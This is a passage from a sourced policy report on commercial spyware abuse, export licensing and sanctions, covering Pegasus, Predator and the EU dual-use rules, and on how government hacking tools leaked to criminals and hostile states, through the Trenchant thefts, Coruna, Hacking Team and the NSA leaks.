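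| Count | Everyone in it | Known targets outside crime and terrorism | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus Project list | More than 50,000 numbers | At least 180 journalists and 85 human rights defenders | Most owners unidentified; selection does not mean infection |
| Attack through WhatsApp, April and May 2019 | About 1,400 phones and other devices | More than 100 journalists and human rights defenders | One method of attack over two months |
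| Polish agencies, 2017 to 2022 | 578 people | Several, including Brejza | No published review of each case |

The WhatsApp figures come closest to a rate of abuse. WhatsApp detected the attack on its own servers, so it could list targets whether or not they suspected anything. The Citizen Lab helped identify them and found more than 100 journalists and human rights defenders in at least 20 countries. That is about 7% of the targeted devices, excluding opposition politicians and anyone whose work the researchers could not establish.

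NSO's figure of less than 0.5% counts allegations as a share of uses over three later years, so it is not directly comparable with the figure for spring 2019. But if that spring was typical, misuse was at least 14 times as common as NSO's figure implies. NSO might say it has since tightened its checks, but no comparable list exists to test that claim.

Poland has an official total of people targeted with Pegasus, but no count of how many of those cases were abuses. Adam Bodnar, then justice minister and prosecutor general, told parliament in April 2024 that three agencies had used the spyware on 578 people. Official national totals like this are rare. If an independent body reviewed all 578 cases and published the results, Poland would have the first real abuse rate for any spyware customer.

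The evidence does clearly show that abuse has occurred in the Gulf, Latin America and the European Union, with products from at least two vendors, and that publicity has not ended it. The attack on Kouloglou came after the Pegasus Project had made headlines. Predator turned up on the phone of an Angolan journalist in May 2024, and Amnesty found that a human rights lawyer in Pakistan had been targeted with it in the summer of 2025, as ICIJ reports.

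The evidence does not show what share of all use is abusive, whether that share is rising or falling, or whether one vendor's customers behave better than another's. These gaps matter when weighing spyware's harm against the lives it may save, but they matter less for elections and the press, where a few intrusions can do wide damage. Reading one campaign manager's messages may expose a whole party's plans, and Human Rights Watch found that the Greek spyware scandal frightened far more journalists than those whose phones were infected.

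### Does abuse depend on how democratic the customer is?

Autocracies are more likely than democracies to buy spyware. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compiled an inventory of 74 governments known to have bought spyware or tools for extracting data from seized phones between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. The world had roughly 90 countries of each kind at the time, so about half of the autocracies were known buyers, compared with a third of the democracies. The inventory records purchases, not how often each buyer abused the tools.

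Comparing known abuses would also not settle whether autocracies abuse spyware more often than democracies. Democracies have free newspapers, opposition parties and courts that sometimes order disclosure, so their abuses are more likely to come out. A Saudi journalist inside Saudi Arabia who found Pegasus on a phone would take a serious risk by saying so. Known cases therefore probably understate abuse in autocracies by more, which makes it likely, though not proven, that autocracies abuse spyware more often.

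The consequences do differ. Emirati special forces arrested Mansoor in March 2017, a few days after a customer had selected his number, and held him in a windowless cell. Brejza went through a smear campaign and an election defeat, but he kept his freedom and now sits in the European Parliament. So refusing to sell to autocracies would prevent some of the worst outcomes even if abuse were equally common everywhere.

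Refusing customers with low human rights or press freedom scores would still leave a good deal of abuse in place, because the scores that vendors use do not separate abusers from other governments very well. Among the abusers, Saudi Arabia ranked 170th of 180 countries in the 2021 Reporters Without Borders press freedom index, Mexico 143rd and the United Arab Emirates 131st, but Greece ranked 70th, Poland 64th and Spain 29th. A cut-off strict enough to exclude Poland would have ruled out nearly two-thirds of the countries in the index and still admitted Spain. Greece had fallen to 107th by 2023, too late for a vendor to use the lower score to prevent the abuse. The fall was partly due to the spyware scandal itself and perhaps partly to a change in the index's method.

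## What export licences and sanctions have achieved

Vendors' own checks let many abusive agencies through, so a lot depends on the governments that license the sales. Officials can stop a particular sale in advance by refusing an export licence. Sanctions usually come later and cut a named company, person or country off from money, travel or trade. Governments have used both against the surveillance trade since about 2011. EU countries alone have refused more than 200 licence applications, and US measures badly hurt at least one vendor, but nobody has shown how many people these steps protected.

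### The Wassenaar list

The oldest common rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has kept shared lists of weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. After the 2011 Arab uprisings, reporters found that Western firms had supplied surveillance tools to governments in the region accused of serious abuses. In 2013 the members added to the lists systems that generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which they defined as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections in order to extract or change data.

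That wording covered more than spyware. Security researchers objected that it also described tools for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's system to find its weaknesses, and that it could hinder the reporting of flaws. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to cyber incidents. They did not explicitly exempt penetration-testing tools or exploits, so a licensing officer still has to work out whether a given exploit is meant for testing or spying.

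Putting an item on the list does not stop anyone from selling it, because the arrangement isn't legally binding. A company needs a licence only if its own country has written the list into law, and that country's officials then decide whether to grant one. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that the arrangement recommends a human rights check for exports of conventional weapons but has no equivalent for dual-use goods, the category that includes spyware. They would call spyware "single-use", since its makers design it only for police and intelligence agencies.

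Countries using the same list also interpret its technical definitions differently, require different amounts of evidence before refusing a licence, and vary in how willing they are to refuse one. A tool that falls just short of the technical thresholds may need no licence. New entries on the list require consensus among members, which has been harder to reach since one of them, Russia, invaded Ukraine in 2022.

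Vendors reacted to the 2013 change in different ways. FinFisher, whose spyware had turned up in Egypt and Bahrain, reportedly moved that part of its business to offices in countries outside the arrangement. Others stayed and applied for licences. One European maker of network surveillance systems saw an advantage in being subject to controls, because its government might then give it more political and economic support. But a government that promotes a firm's exports may be slow to refuse them.

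### The EU's stricter law

The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation made the list binding in all 27 member states and added rules of its own, although national authorities still decide on each licence. The controls cover six kinds of surveillance technology:

- telecommunications interception systems, including devices that capture nearby mobile phone traffic;
- internet surveillance systems, which search and index large amounts of network traffic;
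- intrusion software, the category that includes spyware;
- software that police use to analyse communications obtained from phone companies;
- tools that defeat encryption or device locks;
- forensic tools that copy data from a phone, often through a cable.

A "catch-all" clause extends the licence requirement to unlisted surveillance products that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. It applies when the authority warns an exporter that a product may be intended for such a use, or when the exporter learns this from its own checks and tells the authority. Exporters don't have to check, and they may lose the sale if they report what they find. Bromley and Maletta knew of no case in which a warning or a report had led to a licence requirement. By October 2024, only five member states had used a separate power to require licences for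 unlisted products.

The most disputed part of the law is what officials must do about human rights. They must "take into account" the EU's common rules on arms exports. Those rules require refusal if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the product for internal repression or other serious violations. Since April 2025 the rules have also covered products that would "facilitate" such acts, so officials no longer need to show that the product would do the harm directly.

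Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that a duty to consider a country's record is too weak to prevent dangerous exports. An official can read about serious abuses and still conclude that a particular sale poses no clear risk. The guidance is little help because its drafters had military equipment in mind and did not explain how surveillance tools lead to abuse. In many countries an exporter can also challenge a refusal in court, where the government may have to prove a link between a hacked phone and a later arrest. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, set a lower threshold for refusal in 2015. Its officials must refuse internet and mobile surveillance exports if there is "reason to believe" the final recipient will use them for repression.

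The regulation also does not require a licence to move spyware between member states. This gap matters for the European scandals because a firm in one EU country can supply an agency in another without the check that a sale to Rwanda would require.

### Reports that hide the destination

Under the regulation, the European Commission must publish a yearly report on surveillance exports, including the number of applications by item, issuing country and destination, and the decisions on them. Lawmakers expected journalists and campaigners to use these reports to spot dangerous sales.

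In January 2024 the European Commission issued guidelines that made it nearly impossible to tell which technologies companies had applied to export to which countries. Member states now list the technologies in one table and the destinations in another. A reader can see that companies applied to export interception systems and that there were applications for exports to Azerbaijan, but usually cannot tell whether those applications were for interception systems. The destination table also includes applications that officials refused. The guidelines ask for the value in euros of refused exports but not of approved ones, so the public can see how much the controls cost the industry but not how much it earned from the exports that were allowed.

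The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies exported these products that fuller tables might identify them. This is a plausible worry in a country with a single vendor. But the regulation requires the combined figures, without company names. If lawmakers had wanted to keep small groups of exporters from being recognised, they could have said so.

Human Rights Watch therefore sent freedom of information requests to all 27 member states. Seven supplied documents: Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden. Another eight authorities, including two from different Belgian regions, replied that they had reported no such exports. Authorities refused the remaining 12 requests, except for France, which did not reply. Human Rights Watch (2026) said it had obtained data from nearly half of the countries that had sent figures to the Commission. Germany, Greece, Italy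 and Spain refused, so the results contain little information about the EU's biggest exporters. The Netherlands and Slovenia asked the Commission how to respond and then copied its suggested wording almost exactly.

### Azerbaijan, Rwanda and the Circles licences

Two of the replies were detailed enough to match a product with a destination. Bulgaria approved exports of intrusion software, telecommunications interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. Poland approved exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. Poland's approval could be identified only because the country's applications that year covered a single technology and officials refused none.

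Both destinations had a known history of surveillance abuse. Researchers had documented Azerbaijani surveillance of journalists and activists before 2022, and Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Poland's economic development ministry replied that several agencies had examined the risk of human rights abuse and found none. Given Rwanda's record, that answer is hard to accept without seeing the assessment. The reply also supports Human Rights Watch's complaint that officials can satisfy a duty to consider human rights without changing their decision.

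The records show that governments approved sales to likely abusers, but they don't identify the products, the agencies that received them or anyone those agencies spied on. Human Rights Watch's statement that such exports have "likely contributed to abuses" is therefore reasonable but unproven.

Some exports never go through licensing. The Swedish company MSAB makes tools that get past a phone's lock and copy its contents, and trade data show shipments to India every year from 2023. Sweden's export authority said such tools may fall outside the rules because they weren't specially designed for covert surveillance. Bromley and Maletta found a similar gap in the EU's official figures, which contain only two entries for forensic tools for 2021 and 2022, although at least 15 companies in member states supply them.

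In June 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) published more revealing records, covering one Bulgarian company, Circles, from 2018 to 2023. Circles shares a founder, Tal Dilian, with the group that makes Predator. Circles' products locate phones, listen to calls remotely and intercept nearby mobile traffic, mostly without infecting the phone. Bulgaria licensed its exports to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, El Salvador, Mexico, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. The clients were intelligence services, military and police bodies, regional governments and private companies. Some of the private clients may have been affiliates, since the records include exports to NSO Group and its parent company in Israel.

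The Record's *Bulgaria allowed surveillance tech firm to sell products to repressive regimes* describes the tools as sold, but the licences show only that Circles had permission to export them. Some of the licences date from before September 2021, when stricter EU rules took effect. But each licence lasted only a year, so Bulgarian officials had to approve the trade again if a client wanted to keep buying, and they then had another year of news about that client to consider.

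Bulgaria's economy minister wrote in April that the ministry allows no exports that conflict with its human rights commitments and has "zero tolerance for abuses". The Commission replied that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions. Circles did not answer four requests for comment. The Commission was due to begin a formal evaluation of the regulation in 2026 and could use it to replace the reporting tables.

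### Israel as licensing authority and advocate

Israel's defence ministry licenses each sale, so it must have approved NSO's contracts with Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Mexico. Lax enforcement therefore doesn't explain Israel's record. Some of these contracts reportedly also served Israel's diplomacy. Under such a system, the officials who assess whether a buyer will abuse Pegasus work for a government that may want good relations with that buyer.

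The conflict became open in November 2021, when the United States blacklisted NSO. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported that the Israeli defence ministry, which regulated NSO, began lobbying Washington to remove the company from the blacklist, arguing that Pegasus was vital for national security. The ministry also promised to supervise more tightly which government agencies got access.

Later that month the Israeli business daily Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut its list of countries eligible to buy cyber tools from 102 to 37. The ministry dropped Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Mexico and Morocco, among others, including several of the governments with the worst documented abuse. The practical effect is less clear. NSO's customer total fell only slightly between its 2021 and 2023 reports, but that total combines old and new customers, so it doesn't show how many applicants the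 ministry turned away.

The timing suggests that the American blacklisting moved the ministry. Researchers had been publishing evidence of Pegasus abuse since 2016, but the reported cut came three weeks after the blacklisting. A licensing state with its own interests in a sale may respond more readily to pressure from an ally than to harm to the people targeted.

### What the United States did to vendors

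The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them technology subject to US export rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Biden Administration Should Continue Rebuffing NSO Group's Latest Lobbying Efforts* describes the listing as restricting the transfer of certain technology and information. Being listed makes American components and services harder for NSO to get and discourages banks and investors, but it does not forbid the company to sell Pegasus.

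In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO and another Israeli spyware vendor, Candiru, to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. It added firms in Russia and Singapore at the same time. In July 2023 it added four companies in the Intellexa and Cytrox group, based in Greece, Ireland, North Macedonia and Hungary.

Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, bars US agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the government or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or person. In February 2024 the State Department announced visa restrictions for people who misuse spyware or profit from its misuse. That year the Treasury also imposed sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa, saying that they had helped others target Americans, including officials.

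The listing put pressure on NSO. *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce*, published by Lee's office, describes a severe decline in the company's finances after the listing. Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump* reports that NSO spent at least $7.6 million on US lobbying from 2020 to 2024, largely to overturn the restrictions. Lee is a critic of NSO, but the company's spending is good evidence that it considered the listing damaging.

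### Where the American measures stand in 2026

The Trump administration has kept most of this system but loosened parts of it. In May 2025 it reportedly declined to take NSO off the list. American investors then bought the company and brought in David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, to lead it. *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (Kahana, 2025) quotes him calling the listing "political" and promising to have it lifted. NSO was still restricted in May 2026, when Lee demanded a briefing on the administration's dealings with it.

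Intellexa has had more success. Villpress' *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism* reports that in December 2025 the administration lifted sanctions on three Intellexa executives, which gave other vendors hope of similar treatment. By contrast, Masnick and Cushing report in *entity list* that in September 2026 lawmakers asked the commerce secretary to blacklist Appin, an Indian firm accused of hacking for hire.

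The Commerce Department has also postponed a rule that would make blacklisting harder to evade by extending controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, in every industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) delays the rule until 10 January 2027. Until then, officials generally have to find and list each affiliate separately.

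The purchasing rule has had its hardest test at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In September 2024 ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, the maker of the spyware Graphite. According to Access Now, a digital rights group, the government stopped work on the contract in October, a week after the news broke, to check that it complied with the executive order. ICE revived the contract in August 2025, by which time Paragon had an American owner. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation called the deal an "end run" around the order, which is aimed at spyware under foreign control. American ownership may reduce the risk of foreign spying on US officials, but it gives the people ICE investigates no extra protection.

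It is unclear what ICE did with the contract. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that the agency's acting director confirmed in April 2026 that it was using spyware, but leaves open whether it ever used Graphite. Access Now took the director's statement to mean Paragon's tools, but Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE to gain access to sophisticated foreign-made spyware* notes that his letter to Congress named no company. The contract had closed on 20 January, and in May the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had no relationship with Paragon. In a July letter, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) asked for the contract papers and any analysis of compliance with Order 14093. The order was still in force, but senators did not have a clear account of what ICE had bought.

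### Resellers and moves abroad

Judging by where its companies are based, the spyware trade looks easy to control. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 spyware makers in 18 countries. Of these companies, 25 are in India, Israel and Italy, so three governments could in principle license exports by more than half of them.

The businesses around those makers are much more scattered. The *Mythical Beasts* project, run by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traces vendors and their suppliers, investors, holding companies and individual owners. Its 2025 edition covers 561 such entities in 46 countries. Of the 130 additions, 43 began operating in 2024, after the main American measures. Another 20 were US investors, so American money was still flowing into a trade that the US government was trying to shrink. The dataset goes back to 1992 and depends on public records, so its growth partly reflects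 better searching.

In the first edition, the Atlantic Council found that vendors regularly change their names and engage in "strategic jurisdiction hopping", moving to countries with more convenient rules. Circles moved from Cyprus to Bulgaria, and Intellexa put companies in several European countries. A licence refusal by one government has little effect if the same people can apply to another government under a new name.

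Resellers and brokers create a different problem because a licence application may name one of them as the buyer, while the agency that will use the product may buy it in a later sale. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, reports that intermediaries have enabled deals that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented. The 2025 map added only seven intermediaries. Bruce Schneier, in *Surveying the Global Spyware Market*, relays the researchers' warning that this is almost certainly an undercount, since brokers keep out of sight and few reporters study them.

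Export rules written for goods that cross a border are also hard to apply to software delivery. Some vendors appear to let customers use spyware through the cloud, without downloading it. Bromley and Maletta note that states have not yet settled how export controls apply to such access. A hacker for hire may export nothing and just send the client stolen emails. In June 2026, US officials used export powers to cut off foreign users of a hosted AI model, so a government can evidently treat remote access as an export if it wants to.

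### The Pall Mall code

Under *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025), which is non-binding, supporters promise to apply export controls to commercial hacking tools and to look for ways to update those controls.

In *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, which the British foreign ministry funded, Bromley and Brockmann (2026) try to turn those promises into working procedures. They advise governments to define first which tools they mean, since the code does not, and then to combine control lists with catch-all clauses, tell exporters about their duties, check who will use the tools and for what, and publish what they license. They also recommend considering equipment related to spyware. Amnesty found, for example, that Serbian authorities had used phone-unlocking tools to help install spyware on the phones of journalists and activists.

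Governments can keep these commitments without changing much. They promise to establish controls "to the extent possible", to apply them "where applicable" and to explore opportunities for improving them, so a government that refused no sales could still say it had complied.

The list of supporters is a bigger weakness. Bromley and Brockmann name 27 states, including the United States and Italy but not Israel, India, Bulgaria or Cyprus. On the SIPRI map, 15 of the 43 known spyware makers are based in supporting states. Greece, Hungary and Poland have endorsed the code despite their own spyware scandals, which suggests either that their attitudes have changed or that endorsement requires little of them.

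### Sales refused

The EU's figures are the clearest evidence that licensing stops sales. The totals below come from yearly counts that Bromley and Maletta compiled. No refusal totals are available for 2015 or 2018.

| Year | Licences for intrusion software | Licences for all listed surveillance tools | Refusals, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25 | 139 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 192 | 34 |
| 2019 | 8 | 44 | 81 |
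| 2020 | 10 | 37 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 115 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 applications | 288 applications | 37 |

Officials refused 236 exports in six years. The 67 refusals counted for 2020 and 2021 match SIPRI's separate total. In 2017, officials refused 13 exports of intrusion software and licensed 16, so they turned down almost half. For mobile interception equipment, they refused 20 and licensed 168. Licensing officers evidently treated spyware and related products as more dangerous than other surveillance products.

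Refusals outnumbered licences in 2019 but equalled only about 13% of applications in 2022, the first full year under the stricter regulation. Officials may have become more lenient, or exporters may have stopped applying for licences they expected to be refused. The trend is also uncertain because only 14 member states supplied data for 2022 and the categories had changed. Some of the "intrusion software" may have been advanced testing tools for security firms. The totals don't include the reasons for refusals, some of which may have concerned national security.

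EU member states share their licensing decisions, so a refusal in one country has some influence in the others. A buyer whom Germany has turned away can still apply through Bulgaria, but Bulgarian officials will know about the refusal. Vendors in countries outside these arrangements face no similar constraint.

### Vendors weakened

Most of the evidence concerns NSO. Its finances deteriorated after the United States added it to the Entity List in 2021, and it changed owners. The listing probably caused much of this, but the Pegasus Project had appeared four months earlier and WhatsApp was already suing. Bromley and Maletta credit American controls and sanctions with a significant impact, but think they worked better because the government combined them with purchasing limits and diplomacy.

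A weakened vendor can still do harm. NSO kept dozens of customers, and attacks using Predator spyware continued in 2025, after two rounds of sanctions on its maker, Intellexa. Financial trouble might also tempt a company to accept customers it would once have refused.

### Victims spared

No study has counted the people whom a licence refusal or a sanction saved from surveillance. That would require knowing which agency was unable to buy the spyware, whom it planned to target and whether it bought something similar elsewhere. Licensing files might show which agency it was, but its targets and other purchases are recorded in its own files and those of rival vendors. A fall in confirmed infections wouldn't show that the restrictions had worked, because it could equally mean that spyware had become harder to detect.

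Licensing has probably still spared some people from harm. Many governments buy intrusion software because they cannot build it, and some of the buyers affected by those 236 refusals must have waited, paid more or settled for a worse product. If the buyer was a security service that jails critics, even a year's delay could have kept a few of them from being caught.

Refusing a licence can also work after the first sale. A customer needs new exploits from the vendor as phone makers fix old flaws. If the law covers updates and support, officials can therefore disable a system the customer already has by refusing to renew the licence. In 2015, Germany extended its controls to technical support for surveillance tools that companies had already exported, but the EU did not copy that provision in its 2021 regulation.

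## How government hacking tools reached other buyers

An export licence covers only a sale for which someone has sought permission. Hacking tools have also reached criminals and hostile states through theft by an employee, a break-in at a vendor and unlicensed resale by brokers. In the best-documented case, the vendor sold only to the United States and a few close allies.

### The thefts at Trenchant

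Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, finds software flaws and builds exploits for them. Its customers are intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes countries, which supporters of customer vetting would consider among the safest buyers. Peter Williams, an Australian who rose to become Trenchant's general manager, had earlier worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's counterpart to the NSA. He stole at least eight exploits or parts of exploits between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg.

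Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the fullest account, based on court records. Williams first contacted the broker in April 2022 under the name "John Taylor" and signed a contract worth about $240,000. He signed a separate contract for each tool, and the broker generally paid one sum after confirming that the code worked and more if it kept working. In one case Williams promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. His biggest contract, from December 2023, was for $2 million. Together the contracts promised him more than $4 million, of which he received at least $1.3 million.

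Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams was authorized to use the network and carried copies out on a portable drive. In October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, the company learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. It opened an inquiry and had the person running it report to Williams. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network except that a former employee had improperly connected a device to the internet. Trenchant suspended and then fired another worker, who says he leaked nothing.

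Williams kept selling after learning that a broker in South Korea was using code he had sold to the Russians. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* describes that broker as reselling the code. In June 2025 he sold another exploit for $500,000, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. He confessed in August, when the agents showed him their evidence, and pleaded guilty in October to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports that prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing.

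The usual figure for the damage is $35 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives this as the contractor's loss, which Williams admitted causing. The figure seems to have started as his own guess, made to FBI agents, at what just two of the eight tools were worth. Zero Day reported that in May 2026 the court ordered him to pay his former employer and its parent company $10 million, on top of $1.3 million in restitution already agreed. The companies' evidence is sealed, so outsiders can't tell which figure is more accurate. Both measure lost business and leave out harm to anyone a later buyer hacked.

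Very little is public about those people, and no public record names a victim. The judge said Williams had acknowledged harming US and Australian intelligence services. The US attorney described what the tools could do, saying they would have let Russia into "millions of digital devices". Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products, that his client had picked those least likely to cause harm, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that a foreign government would get them. That last argument is hard to believe, because Operation Zero publicly advertises that it sells to the Russian government.

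### What an exploit broker does

Brokers buy exploits from their developers and resell them to agencies, spyware vendors or other brokers. Staged payments like the ones Williams agreed to are a sensible precaution for the buyer, since a single software update can make an exploit worthless. They also give the seller a reason to hope that nobody finds and fixes the flaw.

According to the US Treasury, as summarised in Hansen's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, the firm offered bounties of a million dollars or more for exploits in American software and did not disclose the flaws to the software's makers. The Treasury says it also recruited hackers on social media, courted foreign intelligence services and marketed its exploits to customers outside NATO. Operation Zero therefore also chose its customers by category, but it favoured a different set of states. A tool that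 spreads beyond one government's approved customers may end up with those approved by another.

Treasury says the broker resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it has not identified. On the day of the sentencing, the United States imposed sanctions on the broker, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, his assistant, a company of his in the United Arab Emirates, two associates and a second brokerage run by one of them. The other associate, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang, according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026). If the suspicion is right, a broker holding tools built for Western spies had an associate in a gang that extorts money from hospitals, though this isn't evidence that Trickbot got any of the tools.

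The sanctions were also the first under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. They freeze any property the targets have in the United States and stop Americans from doing business with them. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the government applied the law to those who bought and resold the stolen goods, not treating it as limited to the thief.

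The sanctions may do little to hurt a firm that pays in cryptocurrency and has the Russian state as a client. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says Zelenyuk probably set up the Emirati company partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts. The prison sentence may do more good, because it could deter people who have hacking tools to sell and live where American or allied police can reach them.

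### Coruna, from a vendor's customer to criminals

Outsiders rarely see stolen exploits change hands, but an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna is a partial exception. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits arranged in five chains. The exploits in each chain work together to take control of a phone. The kit worked on iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023.

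Google saw it with three users in 2025:

- In February, a customer of a surveillance vendor was using parts of it in highly targeted operations. Google names neither the vendor nor the customer.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden it on many hacked Ukrainian websites, from shops to suppliers of industrial equipment. It attacked only selected iPhone users in one area.
- By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on a large number of fake financial websites. They attacked any iPhone user who visited, wherever that person was.

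Within a year, the kit went from being used to spy on chosen people to being used for indiscriminate theft. The criminals' version searched phones for bank details and for the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency accounts, and it had add-ons for taking data from 18 cryptocurrency apps. The CyberWire, citing CyberScoop, reports that at least 42,000 devices were compromised. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* reports that iVerify, a phone security firm that found the kit independently, considers this the first publicly observed mass attack on iPhones.

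Google says it is "unclear" how the kit spread, though it suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. The dates are only when Google noticed each user, so the Russian group may have had Coruna before February. Both later users may also have bought it from the same seller, rather than one getting it from the other.

The criminals carelessly put online a debugging version of the tool, which still contained the developers' internal names for the exploits. Someone who had only intercepted an attack on one phone would be unlikely to have that version. The criminals, or whoever supplied them, more probably got a copy that came from the developers' side.

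### Who built it

Google does not say who made Coruna. It notes only that the code contains extensive documentation in native English.

iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) lists the Coruna hacking kit as built by the United States, then leaked or stolen and resold. CyberScoop reported more cautiously that it "may have originated" in a leaked US government framework. The CyberWire, summarising CyberScoop's story, wrote that the framework "appears to have been developed" by the US government, although the evidence had not changed.

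The best technical clue comes from Kaspersky (2026), a Russian company that compared Coruna's code with that of Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it exposed in 2023 after dozens of its own employees' iPhones were infected. Kaspersky is confident that the same author wrote the exploits both used to attack the core of the iPhone's operating system. It also found that somebody had kept the code up to date, adding support for Apple processors released in late 2023. Russia's security service blamed the United States for Triangulation at the time, but Kaspersky has not named a government.

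Press reports have also linked Coruna to the tools that Williams stole. The link is plausible because Trenchant writes exploits in English for American agencies, Williams was selling to a Russian broker in the right years, and a suspected Russian group was Coruna's second known user. But the same facts would fit a leak from another English-speaking developer. Prosecutors have not publicly identified the eight components, and Google did not connect Coruna to Trenchant in its report. Until somebody can compare the stolen code with Coruna, the link remains a guess, and the 42,000 phones should not count as damage done by Williams.

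### Spies and vendors with the same exploits

In August 2024 Google's threat analysts reported a case similar to Coruna's. APT29, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had planted exploits on Mongolian government websites. The exploits were identical or strikingly similar to ones that Intellexa and NSO had used earlier. In the clearest instances, the group was using them about two months after the vendors' versions first appeared. Apple and Google had already fixed the flaws, so the attacks worked only on devices without the updates. Google did not know how the group had got the exploits, and the match doesn't show that either vendor sold to Russia.

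The most recent example is even harder to describe as a leak. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) covers another iPhone exploit chain, which several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups had used since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Tools from one vendor, the Turkish company PARS Defense, were used in Turkey in November and by a different customer in Malaysia in January. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was attacking Ukrainians with DarkSword by December.

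That group started later than the others but had a version that worked on fewer releases of the iPhone software. If the exploit chain had passed from one user to the next, the last user would probably have had the newest copy. It seems more likely that a common supplier sold it to several buyers at different times. In that case, nobody betrayed an approved customer, because the exploit was never exclusive. Even if a vendor vets its buyers carefully, the person who sold it the exploit can still sell the same one to a hostile intelligence service.

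### Hacking Team and the NSA

The older cases caused damage faster, because somebody published the tools for anyone to take.

Hacking Team was a Milan company that sold spyware to police and intelligence agencies. In July 2015 an intruder calling himself Phineas Fisher put about 400 gigabytes of its emails, contracts and source code online. The files included exploits for flaws in Adobe's Flash Player that Adobe did not know about. Within about two days, before Adobe could issue a fix, criminals had added one of these exploits to the kits they used to attack website visitors. The Finnish security firm F-Secure later found that by early 2016 an espionage group called Callisto was using the leaked spyware against officials, military staff and journalists in Eastern Europe and the South Caucasus. Britain has since tied Callisto to Russia's Federal Security Service.

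The business continued after the breach. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) cites a report that a successor company, Memento Labs, makes spyware that has been used against media outlets, universities and government bodies in Russia and Belarus.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing the NSA's hacking tools in August 2016, with no vendor or sale involved, and published the most damaging batch in April 2017. Four weeks later, WannaCry, a self-spreading program that used an exploit from that batch, locked the files on more than 200,000 computers around the world and disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies such as the shipping line Maersk.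 A White House estimate put NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion.

Microsoft had released a fix a month before the April publication, reportedly because the NSA had warned the company. Both attacks spread through machines that nobody had updated. The public has never learned how the tools left the agency.

In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers released anything. Symantec thought the group had most likely recorded an American attack and built its own versions from what it saw.

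### Which routes customer vetting could close

| Tools | How they got out | Next known users | Delay | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's code | Break-in at the vendor | Criminals, then Callisto | Days, then months | Attacks on website visitors, officials and journalists |
| NSA tools published in 2017 | Unknown; an insider or a break-in | North Korea, then Russia | Four weeks after publication | Hospitals disrupted; damage above $10 billion |
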